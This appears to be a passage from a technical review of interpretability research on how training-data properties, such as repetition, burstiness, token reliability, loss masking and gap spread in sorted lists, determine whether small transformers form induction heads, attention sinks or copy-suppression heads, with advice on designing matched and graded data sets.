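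Adhikari's results follow this pattern closely. A one-layer model with one head gave about 50% probability to each of the two names in the sequence. With two heads, each four dimensions wide, the one-layer model reached 100% accuracy. The first head attended almost equally to the first two names and copied both. The second put about half its attention on the repeated name, and its output pointed mostly in the direction of the correct name minus the incorrect one. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) cites a related theoretical result that two narrow heads can solve tasks that one head of any width cannot.

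The trained second head differs from the one worked out on paper. Adhikari reports that it also attends to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. In a one-layer model, the head cannot select a name because it is unrepeated, since the scores for the first two positions do not depend on the third. For a given pair of names, the ratio of attention between them is therefore the same whichever one is repeated. If the average pattern differs between A B B and A B A, the head must be treating some names differently from others.

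The model relies heavily on position information, without which the same architecture reached only about 70% accuracy. A model with two layers and one head per layer performed about as well as the one-layer, two-head model, but with a different circuit. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%, and removing it from the values lowered accuracy by about 93%. Removing it from the keys, the connection an induction head relies on, lowered accuracy by only about 27%.

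Adhikari suggests that circuits in large pretrained models may be more complex than a task requires because those models have to do many things at once. The experiment offers limited support for this. The one-layer solution depends on the names always occupying the same three positions, as they do in the symbolic task but not in English sentences. Every training batch also contained all 60 sequences, leaving none to test whether the model had learned a general rule. The result does show that a circuit found in a language model can be a poor guide to the one that training on a small synthetic version of the same task will produce.

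### When training selects another circuit

A correct analysis can still give a wrong prediction, because training doesn't necessarily find the smallest circuit or even the one with the lowest final loss. Counting is the clearest case. Zsámboki and colleagues give a solution that uses one-dimensional embeddings, but none of the 650 single-head models they trained at that width learned a perfect head. When they widened the embeddings to 32 dimensions and kept the head one-dimensional, 17 of 100 models did.

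In the Markov task, the outcome depends on a race. Gibson and colleagues explain it by treating the model's prediction as a mixture of the predictions of two circuits, a and b:

prediction = ϑ · predictionₐ + (1 − ϑ) · prediction_b

During training, ϑ rises when circuit a gives the correct token a higher probability than circuit b does. ϑ also scales the training signal that reaches circuit a. A circuit with an early lead therefore learns faster while its competitor learns more slowly, and the leading circuit can win even if its competitor would have reached a lower loss.

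The induction head takes about the same time to form however many transition tables there are, but memorising takes longer as the number grows. The model switched from memorising to using an induction head at about 94 tables. To test whether this happens because the model adopts whichever solution it learns first, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the previous-token attention without changing what the model could compute, and the switch point roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the second MLP the identity of the table in use, the switch point rose about tenfold. Both shifts are in the direction this explanation predicts, which is strong evidence for it, at least for small models on this task.

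Close to the crossover point, the seed can determine the result. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models with 94 tables, changing only the seed. Some models formed an induction head early, others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between. A researcher who compares conditions using one run each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the data.

Which heads a model has also depends on how long it trains. Above 94 tables, a model forms the induction head first but may later replace it with the memorising circuit, which reaches a lower loss on the training tables. Gibson and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from how long the switch took, that it stops happening at about 7,000 tables. Between 94 and about 7,000 tables, a prediction that the model will have an induction head could therefore be right at one checkpoint and wrong at a later one.

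Theory gives only a rough guide to how long to train before checking for heads. Muşat and colleagues proved that in their simplified item-label model, the time for an induction head to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would take about four times as long. For a simplified Markov model trained only on the last token of each sequence, Gibson and colleagues derived a time proportional to N / log N, where N is the sequence length, so doubling the length would less than double the time. The two tasks call for nearly the same circuit, but a training time that suits one may be far too short for the other.

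## Building data sets that differ in one property

Two data sets built to differ in one property usually differ in others too. Replacing the repeated string in the opening example with random symbols removes the repetition, but it also makes the second half of every sequence unpredictable. If an induction head forms only on the data with the repeated string, either the repetition or the predictability could be the cause.

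### Making a matched pair

The simplest way to make two data sets differ in one property is to generate both with the same program and change only the setting that controls that property.

1. Write the generator so that both conditions share all the code except the part that reads this setting.
2. Use the same random seed for both, so that each sequence in one condition has a counterpart in the other.
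3. Draw a large sample from each condition and measure every property in the table below.
4. Remove every difference that the design allows, and write down the rest.
5. Test all the models on the same sequences, whichever condition they trained on.

| What to equate | Why a difference matters |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | It sets the size of the embedding and output matrices, so the models would differ too |
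| Sequence length | It affects how many predictions each sequence supplies and how far back a head must search |
| Token frequencies | Heads learn to match common tokens sooner than rare ones |
| Conditional entropy | It sets the lowest loss a model can reach |
| Number of distinct training sequences | A model can memorise a small set |
| Special tokens | Start tokens and separators mark positions and can become attention sinks |
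| Positions at which loss is computed | Training shapes only the behaviour that affects a counted prediction |

The vocabulary is easy to change by accident. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) trained transformers on sequences ending with a cue for an earlier token. The model had to predict the token that came after that earlier token. The cue was either the earlier token itself or a separate symbol for it. Separate symbols usually led to fewer attention sinks, but they also raised the vocabulary from 51 tokens to 101. A cleaner comparison would give both models 101 entries and leave 50 unused in the condition without separate symbols.

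Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token given the tokens before it. Suppose the vocabulary has 50 symbols and each sequence is a random string of 20 symbols, shown twice. In the first half, every symbol is equally likely, so the lowest possible loss is ln 50, or about 3.91 nats per token. In the second half, it is zero, so the average over the sequence is 1.96. In the fully random condition, it is 3.91 throughout. Given only the previous token, the entropy is 3.91 nats in both conditions, because repeating random strings doesn't make any pair of symbols more common across the data set. The two conditions therefore have the same frequencies of neighbouring pairs but differ in how predictable the next token is from the whole context.

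Changing the property can also change the number of distinct sequences. With three symbols and a string of four repeated to make eight, there are only 3⁴ = 81 repeated sequences, compared with 3⁸ = 6,561 random ones of the same length. A model could memorise the 81 without an induction head. With 50 symbols and a string of 20, there are too many sequences of either kind to memorise.

### Shuffled controls

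A shuffled control randomly reorders the tokens within each sequence from the structured condition. This preserves the sequence's length and the number of times each token occurs. Start tokens and separators should stay in place, and the loss should cover the same positions as in the structured condition.

Shuffling a repeated sequence preserves how often each symbol occurs. If every training sequence repeats four different symbols, as in 7 2 9 4 7 2 9 4, each symbol still occurs exactly twice after shuffling, as in 2 7 7 4 9 2 4 9. A model that has read 2 7 7 4 9 2 4 can predict that the last symbol is 9, and at earlier positions it can rule out any symbol that has already occurred twice. Duplicate-token heads could therefore improve predictions in the shuffled control as well. The control also has more distinct sequences, because the same four symbols can form 24 repeated sequences but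 2,520 shuffled ones.

Shuffling can also remove more than the repetition. If the tokens are letters in English words, random order removes the regularities of spelling too, and either loss could explain a missing head. When each sequence contains a string and its repeat, one alternative is to swap the second halves of different sequences. Each half keeps its internal order and the data set keeps its token frequencies, but the second half no longer matches the first. Unlike shuffling, swapping reduces the number of repeated tokens in the sequences. If induction heads form in the original condition and in neither control, then neither repeated tokens alone nor local order alone is enough to produce them.

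### Fixed and random triggers

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, compared two data sets that both require the model to look up answers in the context. The tokens were 65 characters, and most characters followed one another with the frequencies found in a small collection of Shakespeare's text. A few characters in each sequence were triggers. Within a sequence, the same output character came after every occurrence of a given trigger. If π(j | i) is the ordinary probability that character j follows character i, then the generator used

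p(j | i) = π(j | i) if i is not a trigger

p(j | i) = 1 if i is a trigger and j is its output, and 0 for every other j

For example, if t is a trigger with output s, every t in that sequence is followed by an s. In both conditions, the generator drew new outputs for every sequence, usually giving all characters an equal chance, so t may have a different output in the next sequence. One condition used the same triggers in every sequence, while in the other the generator also drew new triggers each time.

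The model was a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, MLPs and a width of 128. Each training step used 512 new sequences of 256 characters. Bietti and colleagues measured accuracy on the outputs from each trigger's second occurrence onward, because the first output is unpredictable. Accuracy was over 99% with fixed triggers and 95% with random ones, compared with about 55% for one-layer models.

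They also plotted the attention patterns on test sequences. The first-layer head attended to the previous token in both conditions. With fixed triggers, the second-layer head was active only for those triggers. With random triggers, it responded to every repeated character, whether or not it was a trigger in that sequence. So an induction head formed in both conditions, but random triggers made it more general.

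Bietti and colleagues explain this by treating the head's QK circuit as a memory that stores one match per trigger. Let w(k) be the vector for token k, and let w₁(k) be the vector that the previous-token head writes when it copies k. The circuit they propose is

W = Σ w(k) w₁(k)ᵀ, summed over every token k that can be a trigger

When the current token is k, this matrix gives a high score to positions that follow an earlier k. The sum needs only a few terms when the triggers are fixed, but when they are random, any character may be a trigger, so the model has to learn a match for every character. This fits the paper's finding that induction developed more slowly with random triggers.

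The lower accuracy with random triggers doesn't necessarily mean that the head was worse. When the triggers are random, a model that has seen t followed by h only once can't tell whether t is a trigger or h just happened to come next. With fixed triggers, the model can learn in advance which characters are triggers.

The two data sets also differed in how often triggers occurred. The fixed triggers were the most frequent characters, while the generator drew random triggers in proportion to their frequency. For example, a vocabulary might have four characters with frequencies of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and each sequence might have one trigger. If we ignore how the outputs change these frequencies, a fixed trigger would account for 40% of the characters, and a random trigger would account for 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 30% on average. The fixed condition would therefore contain more examples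 of the pattern that the induction head has to learn.

Because of this mismatch, the selective head may be responding to common characters rather than to triggers. Frequency does have some effect. In a simplified version of the model trained with random triggers, the stored matches were weaker for some triggers, apparently the rarer ones such as capital letters. Bietti and colleagues also trained the simplified model with the sixth to tenth most common characters as fixed triggers, and it learned more slowly than with more common triggers. That condition could separate the two explanations, because the five most common characters are not triggers in it and only a head that selects common characters would respond to them.

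The choice of outputs matters too. When the generator drew outputs from the ordinary character frequencies, so that the output for t was often h, models trained on the data did worse on unusual outputs. Models trained on equally likely outputs did well on both common and unusual ones. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer already predicts common outputs well, which leaves little training signal for the induction head. The two data sets in a matched pair should therefore also make the answer equally predictable from the current token alone.

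### The loss mask is part of the condition

Two models can be given identical sequences and still be trained differently, because the researcher chooses which predictions count towards the loss. This choice, called the loss mask, is part of the data condition, so a complete description of a data set must include it.

An experiment in the appendix of Varre and colleagues shows how much the mask can matter. The sequences described above began with a start token and k random tokens, and only the last token, after the cue, was predictable. They trained two-layer transformers with one to eight heads per layer, using the loss

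L = λ · (1/k) · L_random + L_induction

where L_random is the loss on the random tokens and L_induction is the loss on the last one. With λ = 0, only the last prediction counts. With λ = 0.2, the model also pays a small penalty for predictions on the random tokens, where the best it can do is to give every token an equal probability.

Varre and colleagues called a second-layer head a sink head if it gave more than 90% of its attention to the start token at positions where the next token was random. They kept only models with more than 95% accuracy on the last token. With λ = 0, the heads duplicated one another and almost none were sink heads, for every attention function they tested. With λ = 0.2, sink heads formed, and they were more common with softmax and other functions that produce positive weights summing to one.

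The architecture helps explain the difference. In a two-layer model, a second-layer head's output at one position affects only the prediction at that position. If only the last prediction counts, the head's output at the random positions doesn't affect the loss, so training doesn't push the head to become inactive there. Its attention at those positions is a by-product of weights learned for the last one. When predictions of the random tokens also count, an active head can make them worse by favouring some tokens over others, and attending to the start token avoids this. A researcher who used only λ = 0 would have concluded that the attention function makes almost no difference to sinks.

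The same problem can arise when comparing published models. Muşat and colleagues computed the loss only on the answer to the final query, while Bietti and colleagues also trained their models to predict ordinary characters. A difference in attention sinks between their models could come from the task or from the loss mask.

### Removing the reward for copying

Şahin and colleagues varied the loss mask between their two main models. Both models read the same text in the same order, so vocabulary, sequence length and token frequencies matched exactly. Only the altered model had a mask that excluded copyable tokens from the loss. For example, the mask excludes the second B in A B … A B, but not the C in A B … A C.

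The altered model's shortage of strong induction heads came from a single seed, but two more pairs of runs showed the same shortage. In the ordinary models, 8 and 9 of the 128 heads scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 1 and 2 in the altered models. These runs used different hardware and numerical precision from the main ones, so they are not exact replications, but chance is unlikely to explain such consistent results. By the end of the main run, the altered model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

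However, the experiment is better described as rewarding models for not copying than as removing the incentive to copy, because the mask selects tokens by what actually came next. If the current token has occurred before and the next token still counts toward the loss, the next token must differ from the one that followed the earlier occurrence. Copying is therefore always wrong in these cases, and a head can reduce the loss by attending to the earlier continuation and lowering its probability. This would explain why most of the altered model's strongest prefix-matching heads suppressed the correct token. It also fits the model's falling accuracy at repeating natural text during training.

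A different mask could separate the two by excluding every prediction made from a token that has occurred before, whatever came next. Training would then neither reward nor penalise simple copying. However, this mask would leave out many more tokens, so the control would have to be a random mask of the same size.

Exact matching also leaves some reward for near-copies, because tokens such as "National" with and without a leading space are separate but have similar embeddings. Şahin and colleagues trained another model with a mask that also covered similar tokens. This mask excluded 52.5% of the data, compared with 31.7% for the original. It reduced accuracy at repeating random sequences by 89%, but the model also did worse on many other tasks.

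Changing the loss mask worked better than acting on the heads directly. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern of an induction head, models learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset the weights of any head that developed strong prefix matching, a smaller model formed three times as many induction heads as usual. Models still learned to copy as long as the data rewarded it.

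### In-context learning without copying

Şahin and colleagues tested whether other in-context abilities depend on induction heads. They used 34 tasks in which the model sees five examples and must produce an answer that follows the same rule. A prompt might list countries with their capitals and end with Egypt, where the answer is Cairo. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered model 19.5%, so the altered model kept most of the ability.

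Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, and the right one often appears among the examples, so a model can score well by copying a label. When the researchers chose examples whose answers differed from the correct answer to the test question, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the altered model rose to 22.1%. This does not show that the altered model is better at the tasks, because it was trained not to repeat earlier continuations, which is an advantage when the right answer never appears in the prompt.

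The translation tasks are more informative, because excluding the answer from the examples made no difference to either model's score. The altered model averaged 6.1% and the ordinary model 4.3%. On tasks such as forming plurals and past tenses, the altered model scored about 40% and the ordinary model about 30%. A tendency not to repeat the prompt may still help the altered model, and both models translated poorly, but there is no sign that weakening the induction heads damaged these abilities. A comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. As expected, performance got worse on tasks that require copying an answer from the prompt.

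One possible reason is that other heads do this work. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words or other units of meaning instead of single tokens. It reports that these heads matter for word translation, while ordinary induction heads matter for copying nonsense exactly. Şahin and colleagues found concept-level heads in the altered model too. They also found function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate, and confirmed by ablation that the model relied on them.

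### When a property cannot change alone

A researcher can't remove every unwanted difference between data sets. Exact repetition always makes later tokens more predictable, so no choice of vocabulary or length can give the two data sets in the opening contrast the same conditional entropy. The researcher should report this difference and, where possible, add a third condition that shares it but lacks the property under study.

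For the opening contrast, a third condition could keep the random first half and generate the second half by a fixed rule, such as 3 always following 7 and 12 always following 3. If the rule is a single cycle through all 50 symbols, every symbol stays equally common, and no symbol repeats within a second half of 20 symbols. The lowest possible loss is again zero in the second half and 1.96 nats on average. But the model can store the rule in its weights, so it doesn't need to search the context. If induction heads form with repeated strings and not with the rule, predictability alone cannot explain them.

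Comparing fixed with random triggers introduces an unwanted difference, because a model can learn the triggers during training only if they are fixed. A third condition could draw new triggers for every sequence and list them at the start. If the head still responded to every repeated character, uncertainty about the triggers would not be the reason. To keep the sequences comparable, those in the other two conditions would need to start with an equally long list of random characters.

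Adding a third condition usually introduces another difference between the data sets. In the rule-based sequences, unlike the repeated or random ones, some pairs of neighbouring symbols are much more common than others. If induction heads failed to form on the rule-based sequences, one explanation would be that the model had learned the common pairs first and then had little to gain from searching the context.

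## Varying a data property by degrees

A matched pair compares only two settings of a property, so it doesn't show what happens between them. In the opening example, either every training sequence contains an exact repeat or none does. If an induction head forms only with the repeats, the researcher doesn't know whether it would also form if 5% of the sequences contained one. Training models at 0%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 100% would show whether the head strengthens gradually or appears only above a threshold. It would also reveal an effect that rises and then falls, which a pair can miss.

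A grid, which varies two properties at once, can separate properties that normally change together. Text that repeats words often also tends to contain more repeated pairs of words, so two natural data sets that differ in one property usually differ in the other. A grid can include data in which words recur often but are followed by a different word each time, and data in which words seldom recur but are nearly always followed by the same word when they do.

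### Burstiness, rarity and skew

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied properties of the training data by degrees to find out which ones lead a transformer to learn from its context. Each sequence contained eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a final image for the model to label. Because a character kept the same label throughout training, the model could memorise the label in its weights (in-weights learning). If the character had appeared earlier in the sequence, the model could instead copy the label from there (in-context learning).

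In "bursty" sequences, the final character appeared three times among the eight examples. Another character also appeared three times, so the model could not answer just by choosing the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the characters were random. Chan and colleagues tested in-context learning with new characters whose labels were assigned at random, so the model could not have stored those labels in its weights. For in-weights learning, they used characters from training that did not appear among the examples.

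As the share of bursty sequences rose, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning got worse. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects. With more characters, each one occurred less often, but the model with 1,600 still memorised them more slowly when compared at the same number of exposures per character.

Chan and colleagues then rotated and flipped the images to create 12,800 classes, and in-context learning improved again. This step may also have given some images more than one label, because some characters look the same after a rotation or a flip. A separate series of experiments showed that giving each character several labels also promotes in-context learning.

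The most informative series varied how unevenly the characters occurred. The probability of the character with frequency rank x was proportional to

1 / x^α

At α = 0, all characters are equally common, and the model learned only from context. At α = 1, it learned from context and also memorised the ten most common characters. At higher values, it lost the ability to learn from context. At α = 3, the three most common characters make up 97% of the data, and even memorisation (in-weights learning) declined. A researcher who compared only α = 0 with α = 3 would have concluded that uneven frequencies only do harm.

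The study measured the accuracy of these 12-layer models but did not identify heads. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) repeated the main series of experiments on a smaller model, which had two attention layers of one head each, followed by a small classifier. Reddy used random vectors instead of images and ran each experiment with six seeds. The number of classes, the number of copies in the context, the variation within each class and the skew all had effects like those in the larger models.

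With the smaller model, Reddy could also see which heads were responsible. In-context accuracy rose slowly and then jumped. The first-layer head spread its attention evenly before the jump, and afterward the two heads showed the attention patterns of an induction circuit. Reddy replaced the attention layers with a formula with only two trainable numbers, one for attention to the previous token and one for matching the final item to earlier ones. This version responded to the data properties in the same way, which is strong evidence that an induction head explains the results in the small model.

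Reddy suggests that the data affect a race between memorising and copying, much like the one Gibson and colleagues later found in the Markov task. More classes slow memorisation, and more copies in the context speed up the induction head.

The two studies found different effects of burstiness. Chan and colleagues' models learned from context when 90% of the sequences were bursty, although some later drifted towards memorisation. Reddy's models always ended up memorising if any sequences were not bursty, because an induction head cannot find a label that isn't in the context. A threshold taken from one study would not have predicted the other's result.

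Reddy also found that the number of possible labels matters. There were usually 32 labels, of which eight appeared in a sequence. The model first learned to guess one of those eight, which raised its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8, and the induction head formed afterwards. When there were only eight labels and each appeared once in every sequence, the task still required an induction head, but the easier first step no longer raised accuracy, and only two of six runs learned to use the context.

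### Frequency and reliability

Making a sequence burstier makes items recur more often and also provides more chances to see the same label follow them. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, separated these two properties:

- Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence.
- Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens whose next token also followed an earlier occurrence.

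In the ten words "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran off", three are repeats (the second and third "the" and the second "cat"), so frequency is 0.3. Of these, only the third "the" is followed by a word that also followed an earlier occurrence, "cat", so reliability is 1/3.

Aoyama and colleagues first ran a simpler series of experiments on natural text, selecting passages to vary the share that contained a repeated pair of tokens. The best prefix-matching score rose with that share, and no induction heads emerged when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair. Selecting passages doesn't control how many repeated pairs each one contains, so they switched to generated text.

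The generator chose tokens using the frequencies of neighbouring pairs in web text, and it imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each 64-token sequence. Each model had two layers, eight heads per layer and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The initial grid used 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for both properties. Within this range, frequency hardly affected whether heads formed, so the researchers added five frequencies from 0.01 to 0.09 and a reliability of 0.2. This gave 10 frequencies and 6 reliabilities, with one model for each of the 60 combinations.

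Induction heads formed when both values were high enough. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the best prefix-matching score in each model with

score = σ(4.299 × (0.472 ln f + 1.251 ln r + 2.322))

where f is frequency, r is reliability and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The boundary is where the predicted score equals 0.5. At that point the expression inside σ is zero, and solving for r gives

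r = 0.156 × f^(−0.378)

The boundary is at a reliability of about 0.89 when the frequency is 0.01, about 0.37 when it is 0.1, and about 0.16 when it is 0.9. Recurring tokens can therefore be rare if they are almost always followed by the same token as before, but no frequency on the grid was high enough to make up for a reliability of 0.1.

The curve is an approximation. At a frequency of 0.1, Aoyama and colleagues report induction heads at every reliability except 0.1 and 0.2, so the model at 0.3 formed them even though the fitted boundary is at 0.37. With only one model per combination, we can't tell whether the curve is slightly wrong there or another seed would have given a different result.

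### Why equal numbers of repeated pairs can have different effects

Multiplying frequency by reliability gives the share of tokens that begin a repeated pair. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 should therefore produce as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but induction heads formed only in the first case.

One reason is that copying is a better bet when it is usually right. Suppose that, without an induction head, the model would give the earlier successor a probability q. If it learns that the true probability is r, its average loss on these predictions falls by

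r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q))

With q = 0.01, the saving is about 3.82 nats when r = 0.9 and 0.14 nats when r = 0.1. Multiplying by frequency gives 0.38 nats per token in the first case and 0.13 in the second. For the same number of repeated pairs, forming the head therefore reduces the loss about three times as much when the pairs are reliable.

The generator may provide another reason. According to the published pseudocode, if the current token has occurred before, the generator repeats an earlier successor with probability r. When it does not copy, it chooses some other earlier token with probability f. But a copied token has also occurred before, so each copy creates a new opportunity to copy. If s is the share of repeated tokens once the process has settled, then

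s = s·r + (1 − s·r)·f, so s = f / (1 − r(1 − f))

For f = 0.1 and r = 0.9, s is 53%, far above the intended 10%. For f = 0.9 and r = 0.1, it is 91%, close to the intended 90%. Multiplying s by r gives the share of tokens that begin a repeated pair, which is about 47% in the first case and 9% in the second. If the code follows the pseudocode, the two data sets have different numbers of repeated pairs, and some of the apparent effect of reliability is due to frequency.

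A better match for the second case is f = 0.01 and r = 0.9, where the share of tokens that begin a repeated pair levels off at about 8%. This combination is almost exactly on the fitted boundary, while f = 0.9 and r = 0.1 is clearly below it. Reliability therefore still seems to matter more than the number of pairs, but the evidence is weaker than the grid suggests. Measuring both properties in the generated sequences, instead of relying on the generator's settings, would settle the question.

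The boundary also does not hold for natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, 64-token sequences had an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. The formula requires a reliability of about 0.30 at that frequency, yet models trained on these sequences did form induction heads. One likely reason is that the generator applied the same reliability to every token. In natural text, a repeated surname may predict its next token very well while a repeated "the" does not, so an induction head can form by helping to predict what follows surnames, even when the average reliability is low.

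### Nine Markov processes

The grid used one set of statistics for neighbouring tokens, taken from web text. Aoyama and colleagues next built nine Markov processes to find out which other properties matter. The overall token frequencies were uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian (a few tokens are very common and most are rare). For each distribution, they built one process in which the next token did not depend on the current one and two in which it did. In one of the dependent processes, the tokens also formed categories whose members had similar successors, as nouns and verbs do.

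The table gives the conditional entropy of each process in bits, before the generator imposed any repetition.

| Token frequencies | Dependent, with categories | Dependent, no categories | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipfian | 6.21 | 6.20 | 9.52 |
| Gaussian | 6.24 | 6.24 | 12.35 |
| Uniform | 6.54 | 6.48 | 13.27 |

With frequency and reliability both at 0.1, no process produced induction heads, as measured by the prefix-matching score. With both at 0.9, all six dependent processes produced them and none of the independent ones did. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, close to the boundary, only the Zipfian process with categories produced them. The shape of the distribution and the categories therefore seem to matter only when there is barely enough repetition for induction heads to form. That conclusion rests on one successful condition, at a point where small differences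 can change the outcome. The uniform processes also fell far from their target for similarity between categories, so they differed from the Zipfian ones in more than token frequencies.

It is tempting to conclude that induction heads need each token to depend on the one before it, but removing this dependence also raised the entropy by between 3 and 7 bits. Some increase is unavoidable. If the overall token frequencies stay fixed, any dependence between neighbouring tokens makes the next token easier to predict, so removing it must raise the entropy. A graded series would help here too. If T is the transition table of a dependent process and every row of U contains the overall token frequencies, then

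T(λ) = (1 − λ)T + λU

has the same overall token frequencies for every λ from 0 to 1. Increasing λ gradually removes the dependence. If the heads disappeared well before λ = 1, a lack of any dependence could not be the reason, and the researcher would have to look at its strength or at the rising entropy.

The result also depends on how the researcher measures an induction head. With frequency and reliability both at 0.9, some models trained on the independent processes had low prefix-matching scores, but they had heads that raised the logit of the correct token, and the models could recall which token had followed an earlier one. Aoyama and colleagues could not explain the low scores and suggest that these models may copy by a different mechanism.

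The underlying process chose tokens independently, but the generator then imposed repeated pairs, so the tokens in the training sequences were not independent and copying could help predict them. I think the safest conclusion is that the independent processes changed how the models copied, or how much of the copying one score detected. The results don't show that models trained on such data cannot learn induction.

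### Sorting lists with different gaps

Graded series can also show how heads divide a task between them. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained one-layer attention-only models with two heads to sort lists of numbers. Each sequence contained ten different numbers between 0 and 50, a separator, and the same numbers in sorted order. Only predictions of the sorted numbers counted towards the loss.

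One layer is enough for this task. At each number in the sorted part, a head attends most to the smallest number in the list that is larger, and its OV circuit copies that number. For example, if the list contains 10, 12 and 15, the head should attend more to 12 than to 15 when it is at 10.

The property that Urdshals and Urdshals varied was the gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. For 4, 9, 12, the gaps are 5 and 3. Choosing ten numbers at random gives a mean gap of 4.7, and removing lists with large gaps reduced it to 2.2. The models went through similar stages at first:

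1. In about the first hundred steps, they learned to sort.
2. Both heads then copied overlapping ranges of numbers.
3. The heads divided the vocabulary, so that each copied different ranges.

The model stayed at the third stage when the mean gap was 4.7. When the gap was 2.2, one head's ranges gradually shrank, and then its OV circuit changed sign. That head became a copy-suppression head, while the other copied the whole vocabulary.

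When Urdshals and Urdshals ablated the copy-suppression head, accuracy did not change, the loss rose slightly, and the model's predictions became less confident. Copy suppression therefore makes correct predictions slightly more confident in this model, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 suggested that it reduces overconfidence.

In the models that divided the vocabulary into ranges, the mean gap also affected the size of those ranges. If a head's attention score falls steadily as the candidate number increases, its scores for 12 and 15 differ by three times the slope. Smaller gaps therefore require a steeper slope to separate neighbouring numbers, and a head can have a steeper slope if it covers a narrower range. As the mean gap varied roughly tenfold, the slope multiplied by the mean gap stayed nearly constant, and the ranges were narrower when the gaps were smaller. These results fit the explanation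 well, but Urdshals and Urdshals did not test it by changing the slopes directly.

### Did only the gaps change?

Reducing the mean gap from 4.7 to 2.2 also reduced the variance of the gaps from 14.7 to 2.2. To separate the two, Urdshals and Urdshals built lists from a fixed set of allowed gaps, such as 2 to 8, and discarded lists that went past 50. They also varied the length of the lists. The table shows selected results from their appendix. "One working head" means the other head's weights had shrunk almost to zero.

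| Lists | Mean gap | Variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 2.0 | 1.6 | One working head |
| Filtered | 2.2 | 2.2 | Copy suppression |
| Filtered | 2.4 | 2.7 | Copy suppression |
| Filtered | 2.7 | 3.9 | Divided vocabulary |
| 23 numbers | 2.2 | 2.3 | One working head |
| 22 numbers | 2.3 | 2.6 | Divided vocabulary |
| Gaps of 2 to 8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | One working head |
| Gaps of 2 to 11 | 5.1 | 6.8 | One working head |
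| Gaps of 2 to 12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | Copy suppression |
| Gaps of 2 to 19 | 5.2 | 10.5 | Copy suppression |
| Gaps of 2 to 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | Divided vocabulary |
| Ten random numbers | 4.7 | 14.7 | Divided vocabulary |

The lists with allowed gaps give the clearest evidence. Raising the largest gap from 11 to 21 left the mean almost unchanged but increased the variance. The result went from one working head to copy suppression and then to a divided vocabulary. Comparing only the two ends of this series would not have revealed copy suppression.

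Urdshals and Urdshals attribute this order to weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. If the gaps vary little, a second head barely improves predictions and weight decay shrinks it. If they vary more, the second head is useful enough to keep for small corrections, and with still more variation it takes over part of the vocabulary. The relative size of the smaller head's weights cleanly separated the three results, which supports this explanation. A model with three heads also developed a copy-suppression head on the original lists, as expected if a surplus head takes on this role. Urdshals and Urdshals did not test whether changing the strength of weight decay moves the thresholds.

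However, the mean and variance do not determine the result across different kinds of lists. Filtered lists with a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 2.7 led to copy suppression, while lists of 22 numbers with almost the same mean and variance led to a divided vocabulary. The variance divided by the square of the mean doesn't determine the result either. This ratio is 0.40 both for the filtered lists that gave one working head and for the lists with gaps of 2 to 21 that gave a divided vocabulary.

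Each method of changing the gaps also changes something else. Longer lists contain more of the vocabulary and supply more predictions per sequence. The lists with allowed gaps never contain neighbouring numbers such as 12 and 13, which are the hardest to separate. In lists of ten random numbers, about one gap in five is 1.

Filtering has a less obvious side effect. The gaps in a sorted list add up to the largest number minus the smallest, so the mean gap of a ten-number list is

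(largest − smallest) / 9

Filtering by mean gap therefore selects lists that cover a narrow range, about 20 numbers wide for a mean of 2.2, compared with 43 for random lists. This makes numbers in the middle of the vocabulary more common than those at the ends. Among all ten-number lists with a range of exactly 20, the number 25 occurs ten times as often as 0, because 0 can only be the smallest number in a list. The comparison is about how the heads divide the vocabulary, so this large change in token frequencies is a serious alternative explanation for any difference in results between the filtered lists and the others.

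A cleaner test would use lists in which every number is equally common and the smallest gap has the same frequency in each condition, varying only the spread of the larger gaps. It would also use more seeds. Urdshals and Urdshals tested three seeds for the original lists but did not check the other conditions systematically. Where seeds gave different results, their table reports the most common result, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

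### When the order of the data matters

Urdshals and Urdshals also took models trained on one data set and trained them further on the other. A model that had divided the vocabulary on lists with a mean gap of 4.7 developed copy suppression when it trained on lists with a mean gap of 2.2. But a model with a copy-suppression head kept it when it trained on the lists with a mean gap of 4.7, even though a model trained from scratch on those lists would have divided the vocabulary.

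They suggest two related reasons. First, a divided vocabulary can change gradually into copy suppression, because one head can take over the other's ranges, but they found no similar gradual route back. Second, the copy-suppression solution had a much lower local learning coefficient, an estimate of complexity that is lower when more nearby settings of the weights have almost the same loss. Such a region may be harder to leave during training.

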